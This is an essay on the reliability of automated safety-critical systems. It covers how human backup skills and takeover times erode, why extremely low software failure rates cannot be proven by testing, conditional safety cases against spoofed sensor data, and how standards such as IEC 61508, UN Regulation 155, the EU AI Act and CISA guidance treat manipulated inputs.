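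Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments, both of which pilots need to do when sensor data is spoofed.

*A Sea of Cyber Threats* (2025) records similar worries from interviews with mariners. Five said younger colleagues relied heavily on electronic charts and GPS, often at the expense of traditional navigation, and four were concerned about the loss of paper charts. Mariners who had experienced a cyberattack were often less confident that they could handle one than those who hadn't. This suggests that some of the others' confidence comes from never having had to handle an attack.

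Doctors may quickly become less skilled at a task when software helps them with it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the software, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the software caused it, a person can become a weaker backup within months, even while doing the job every day.

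### How quickly people take over

Researchers have measured how quickly drivers take over from automated cars in hundreds of experiments, mostly in simulators. *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average time was 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 100 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 700 metres in 20.

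Experiments usually measure takeover time from an alarm telling the driver to take over until the driver first brakes, steers or takes hold of the wheel. Driving properly again takes longer. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. A car that accepts a false position may give no alarm, so the measured takeover times also leave out the time needed to notice and diagnose the problem.

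People notice fewer failures when automation is usually right, so the person backing up a system that rarely fails may be the least attentive. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants flew a simple simulation while software monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Participants caught about a third of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept changing.

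Training people to be sceptical of AI doesn't necessarily stop them from following wrong advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Those who received correct advice scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%. The trial was small and didn't involve real patients, but many of the doctors followed the wrong advice even though they had the facts of each case in front of them.

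### Testing the fallback

A convincing test would recreate the failure that forces the crew to take over, including all the alerts it produces, without warning them beforehand. Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when emergencies were presented as they had been in training, but more slowly and less consistently when they came as a surprise. The test should also use ordinary crews who are almost due for retraining, because their skills are weakest then.

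The test should include both genuine and false warnings. Otherwise, a crew that rejects every warning or always abandons the automation gets a perfect score. Testers need to count how often crews reject genuine warnings and how often they accept false ones.

The operator should work out how much time the emergency allows and count how many crews take over within it. An average takeover time doesn't show whether the slowest crews, who are the ones who crash, would take over in time. By the standard used for the sensor tests, 59 straight successes would be enough to claim a failure rate below 5%. If one crew fails, the operator needs 93 trials to make the same claim. The trials have to trigger the emergency when crews have the least time to respond, since an attacker would do the same.

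Backups that many users share should be tested with all of them asking for help at once. A controller who can guide one aircraft without GPS may not be able to guide twenty. The communication systems need testing too. AVweb reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found weaknesses in aircraft text messaging that could let an attacker send a false cancellation of a clearance. The GAO also found that the FAA can't monitor all such interference in real time and investigates only after someone reports it, so controllers may learn of a problem from the crews who need their help.

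Operators can practice with and test some backup systems during normal service. On a clear day, a crew could fly part of a route by radio beacon while keeping GPS available as a check. The flight would give them practice and reveal beacons that are out of service or too far apart to use.

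## How much proof should a builder owe?

Fifty-nine successful takeovers in a row support a claimed failure rate below 5%, but aircraft equipment has to meet much stricter targets, the best known being less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No sensor is perfect, so a builder who relies on one always has to convince somebody that the remaining risk is acceptable. A numerical target doesn't settle how much evidence that takes, because nobody can show by testing that complex software meets the billion-hour target, and a failure rate means little when an attacker chooses when the failure happens.

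### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that under this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. This assumes roughly 3,300 flight hours per aircraft a year. They don't consider the target unreasonable, because an airliner has many critical systems.

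Showing that a system meets it is much harder. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when λ is exactly at the limit:

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3.0/10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

A single unit would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing. If the average flight lasted two and a half hours, the world's fleet would need about 31 years to log that many hours at its 2025 rate of 38.7 million flights a year. Manufacturers would have changed the software long before then.

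*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing bugs could speed this up. From the first six bugs found in one program, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

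Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for an observer with no prior opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 faultless hours, the chance of another 1,000 without a failure is even, but the chance of another million is only about 0.1%. A good development process adds less confidence than one might hope. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, similar reasoning gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success.

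The airliner target doesn't cover software faults. Regulators instead judge software largely by how developers wrote and checked it. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) repeats Littlewood and Strigini's earlier description of this approach, which was that regulators require a very low failure probability and, because nobody can prove it, accept some other, insufficient method. Some readers called that a caricature. Airliners' good safety record suggests that the practices work against accidental faults, but regulators didn't have that record when they approved the aircraft.

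### Where testing is enough

Testing is more useful for a system that acts only occasionally. Suppose an emergency shutdown system is allowed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which takes three weeks at one a minute. Littlewood and Strigini report that the target for a proposed British reactor was one failure in a billion demands, 100 times stricter than the target for the earlier Sizewell B plant. Testing for that target at the same confidence and pace would take about 5,700 years.

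Faster computers can run many such tests in parallel. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that the result then depends on whether the test equipment and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. Simulated sensors also fail only in ways their programmers thought of. A simulation might include a frozen angle-of-attack sensor but not two that freeze together after someone rinses the fuselage.

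In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk there if they only follow a standard. Ladkin (2005) advises against claiming extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. These positions are compatible because a builder can measure reliability where enough tests are possible and admit elsewhere that it is unknown.

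A small doubt about a safety claim can greatly raise the estimated chance of failure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues want engineers to treat confidence in a claim formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. If the expert is wrong, the system might fail every time. Allowing for that, the chance of failure on each demand could be just over 1%, about 1,000 times the claimed limit. Reducing the doubt would help much more than claiming an even lower failure rate.

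When a target is too strict to prove, Littlewood and Strigini see three options: use the system with limited confidence, don't use it, or openly accept a less strict target, at least at first. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. This suggests that engineers, who can estimate how much risk remains, have no special authority to accept it for other people.

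### Claims that start with the manipulation

In Green's *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, the computer security researcher Luca Arnaboldi says that he can't calculate the probability of an attacker deciding to put a rock on the road. Once the attacker has done so, "the chance is 100%", and the effect on the car is the same as if the rock had fallen there. The risk therefore has two parts:

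chance of harm = chance of the manipulation × chance of harm if it happens

Engineers can often use records to estimate how likely an accidental fault is and how much harm it would cause, but they can't estimate the likelihood of an attack this way. The builder can still limit the harm and claim that, if a particular manipulation happens, the harm will stay below a stated level. With the float switch, for example, the builder can claim that the liquid will stay below 4.58 metres however false the tank's level reading is, as long as the switch works and no other pipe fills the tank.

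A conditional claim can be true but worthless if the builder considers only easy manipulations. For example, a claim about sudden jumps in GPS position doesn't cover slow drift. An independent assessor or regulator should therefore choose the manipulations, with advice from the people a failure could hurt. The assessor or regulator will also have to judge roughly how plausible each manipulation is, because no builder can protect against everything. That judgement only needs to be good enough to decide which manipulations to include, not to estimate a failure rate.

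### A safety case for one function

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that the claims in a safety case have to be explicit because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

Suppose an airliner is following a track over an ocean, where controllers keep neighbouring tracks 23 nautical miles apart. The airliner stops using GPS when the inertial cross-check described earlier raises an alarm. With that check, a false GPS position can be wrong by at most four nautical miles for each hour since the inertial position was last known to be right.

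| Part of the safety case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whatever position GPS reports, two aircraft on neighbouring tracks stay at least 7 nautical miles apart for two hours after their last independent position check |
| Calculation | Each strays by at most 8 nautical miles, and 23 − 8 − 8 = 7 |
| Evidence | Drift records from the inertial units, tests with sudden and slowly growing false positions, and a review of every path by which GPS data could reach the inertial unit |
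| Weakest assumption | The inertial position doesn't depend on GPS in any way |

The weakest assumption fails if the airline fits a hybrid inertial unit, if a software update makes the flight computer prioritize the hybrid position, or if the unit took its starting position from a spoofed receiver at the gate. An assessor should therefore try to disprove this assumption first, and the airline should check it again after every update.

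The claim also holds for only a limited time, because after just under three hours without an independent check, the two aircraft could in theory collide. It covers only navigation, so the position broadcast and the data link each need their own safety case.

### What the rules require

IEC 61508, the standard for safety electronics, sorts safety functions into four levels. At the strictest level, a function that operates continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours on average. Few builders have to make a claim like this about false sensor data. Engineers calculate the failure rate for random hardware failures, but they control software faults by following recommended practices. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard recommends statistical testing of software, but under another part, such tests can hardly demonstrate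 extremely high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what compliance proved.

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 have to consider faults such as a sensor that drifts or sticks. If malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, the 2010 edition also recommends a security analysis. It leaves the details largely to IEC 62443, the family of standards for securing industrial control systems. Under IEC 62443, an operator divides a plant into zones and protects each against attackers with a stated level of skill and resources. The control system must check the form and content of its inputs. A false reading of 3 metres from a 5-metre tank would pass this check because it has the right form and a normal value.

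UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. Green reports that these rules have been mandatory for new vehicles in tens of markets since July 2024. The regulation lists spoofed satellite-navigation messages as a threat, and its remedy is to verify that received messages are authentic and unaltered. This helps against forged messages, but not against a laser aimed at a LiDAR sensor or a correctly signed message with a false position, like the one that misled the traffic lights. Manufacturers must also assess how the vehicle interacts with external systems, which comes closer to covering cascades than the two industrial standards do.

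Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, including with inputs designed to make a model err. That wording fits a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign, but it fits less well when someone holds an ice pack against a thermometer, because the model may respond correctly to the temperature it receives. A court could still count an unprotected thermometer as a vulnerability, but the text is unclear on this. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

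"Appropriate" may require much less than proof. Green describes how Arnaboldi and others tried to prove that a chatbot would always disclose that it was a machine, as a German law requires. They couldn't prove it for every possible question, but the lawyers working with them thought the attempt itself could count as compliance.

National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft largely fall outside Article 15, because the Act leaves them to the laws of their own sectors.

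The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States and six other countries give the most direct advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They recommend checking AI outputs against other sensors and human senses, and switching back to conventional automation or manual control when performance falls below a set threshold. They also recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to that network.

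CISA's guidance is voluntary, however, and it mentions cascades only briefly, as a possible result of compromised AI or of more tightly coupled actions. Under it, operators should list the components that rely on an AI system, but this doesn't extend to other companies that use the system's output.

| Rules | False but well-formed sensor data | Effects on other operators' systems |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Covered as a fault, and as an attack only through a separate security analysis | No specific requirement |
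| IEC 62443 | Partly, through input checks and protected networks | No specific requirement beyond the operator's own risk assessment |
| UN Regulation 155 | Partly, mainly for messages sent to the vehicle | Manufacturers must consider interactions with external systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Partly, but unclear when the model itself makes no mistake | No specific requirement |
| CISA | Yes, through alternative sensors and fail-safes, but voluntary | Mentioned only in passing |

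The right-hand column is weaker. Arnaboldi thinks the greatest exposure arises when components work together, while current standards mostly assess them separately. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, likewise judge that existing certification methods are often insufficient for modern safety-critical vehicles. A modest addition would be to require every builder to tell the recipients of its data how wrong the data could be, and for how long, under each manipulation on the assessor's list. The recipients could then assume these figures in their own safety cases.

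### Flying on despite interference

Airlines have already had to decide whether to keep using data they know may be false. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) is meant to help them. It identifies ways interference could lead to an accident, such as flying into terrain or colliding with another aircraft, and lists the controls that should prevent one. Before departure, airlines should check for known interference and for routes and approaches that don't need GPS. In flight, crews should check their position against radio beacons, inertial instruments and controllers, and report any interference.

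IATA's assessment gives no overall risk rating and never declares the risk acceptable. It only implies that airlines may continue flying if the controls work, and it leaves each airline to judge its own routes. This conditional argument is roughly the right kind, but it sets no limit on harm. It doesn't specify how far an aircraft might stray or which combination of failed controls should stop a flight. The closest it comes is advising airlines to consider how broken radio-navigation equipment limits flying through affected areas.

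The figures in the assessment also measure only signal loss, the easier half of the problem. Aircraft in IATA's data programme lost GPS 57.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, according to provisional figures, compared with 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, many receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover. IATA considers spoofing the greater safety risk but is still developing a way to measure it.

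Some of its recommendations would provide real independence from GPS. IATA wants countries to keep instrument landing systems fully working, and wants air traffic control to have an alarm for aircraft that fly too low. The alarm uses altitude from air pressure, so false GPS altitude doesn't affect it. But the right minimum altitude depends on where the aircraft is. If controllers know its position only from its own GPS-based broadcast, a false position could lead them to apply the minimum for a valley to an aircraft approaching a mountain. The alarm is therefore much more convincing where radar can also locate the aircraft.

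IATA represents airlines, which would lose money if they stopped flying these routes. That financial interest is a reason for aviation authorities to decide when flights should stop, using evidence they have checked themselves. IATA's advice may still be right, and airlines know their operations better than anyone.

### The cost of refusing to build

Refusing to use imperfect data can also kill people. Electronic stability control compares a car's steering angle, wheel speeds and rotation, and brakes individual wheels when the car starts to skid. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimated that it saved 1,949 lives nationwide in 2015. At that rate, false sensor data in these systems would have to kill about as many people each year to cancel the benefit. Each car uses its own sensors, so tampering with one car's sensors doesn't mislead the others. Demanding proof of perfect data integrity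 before allowing this system would have been a serious mistake.

The look-ahead terrain warning is harder to defend because spoofing can mislead it. But an airline that stopped using it everywhere because of false alarms near conflict zones would lose the extra seconds of notice on all its other routes.

People who refuse one option may also choose a more dangerous one instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the 11 September 2001 attacks because they drove instead of flying. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini argue that a moderately dependable surgical robot could still reduce risk if human surgeons fail often.

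This argument is weaker when the benefits and the harm fall on different people. Suppose a connected system saves 20 of its users a year but adds a 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 outsiders. On average, it saves 20 people a year and kills 10. If the real chance is 3%, it kills 30. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart from experience, because the probability of going ten years without an accident is 90% at a 1% yearly risk and 74% at 3%. If the danger is a deliberate attack, the risk may also rise because the system has become a more attractive target.

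The outsiders never agreed to the risk, and the builder may not have to pay for all the damage. Parnas and Perrow would probably reject such a system unless someone could show that it was controllable. But automation can also benefit outsiders, such as pedestrians whom a skidding car would otherwise have hit, so the risk to them isn't enough reason to ban a system. That risk is a good reason to demand stronger evidence wherever one false signal can affect many people at once.

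The builder can often reduce that burden by changing the connections without changing the function. In the earlier example of 10,000 home batteries, one false signal could misdirect 10 megawatts. Dividing the batteries among ten separate signals limits each false signal to 1 megawatt, as long as an attacker can't falsify several together. If the builder can't show that the signals are separate, they could have each battery respond to the voltage and frequency at its own socket instead. The owners would lose some of the income from coordinated trading, but their batteries would still work.
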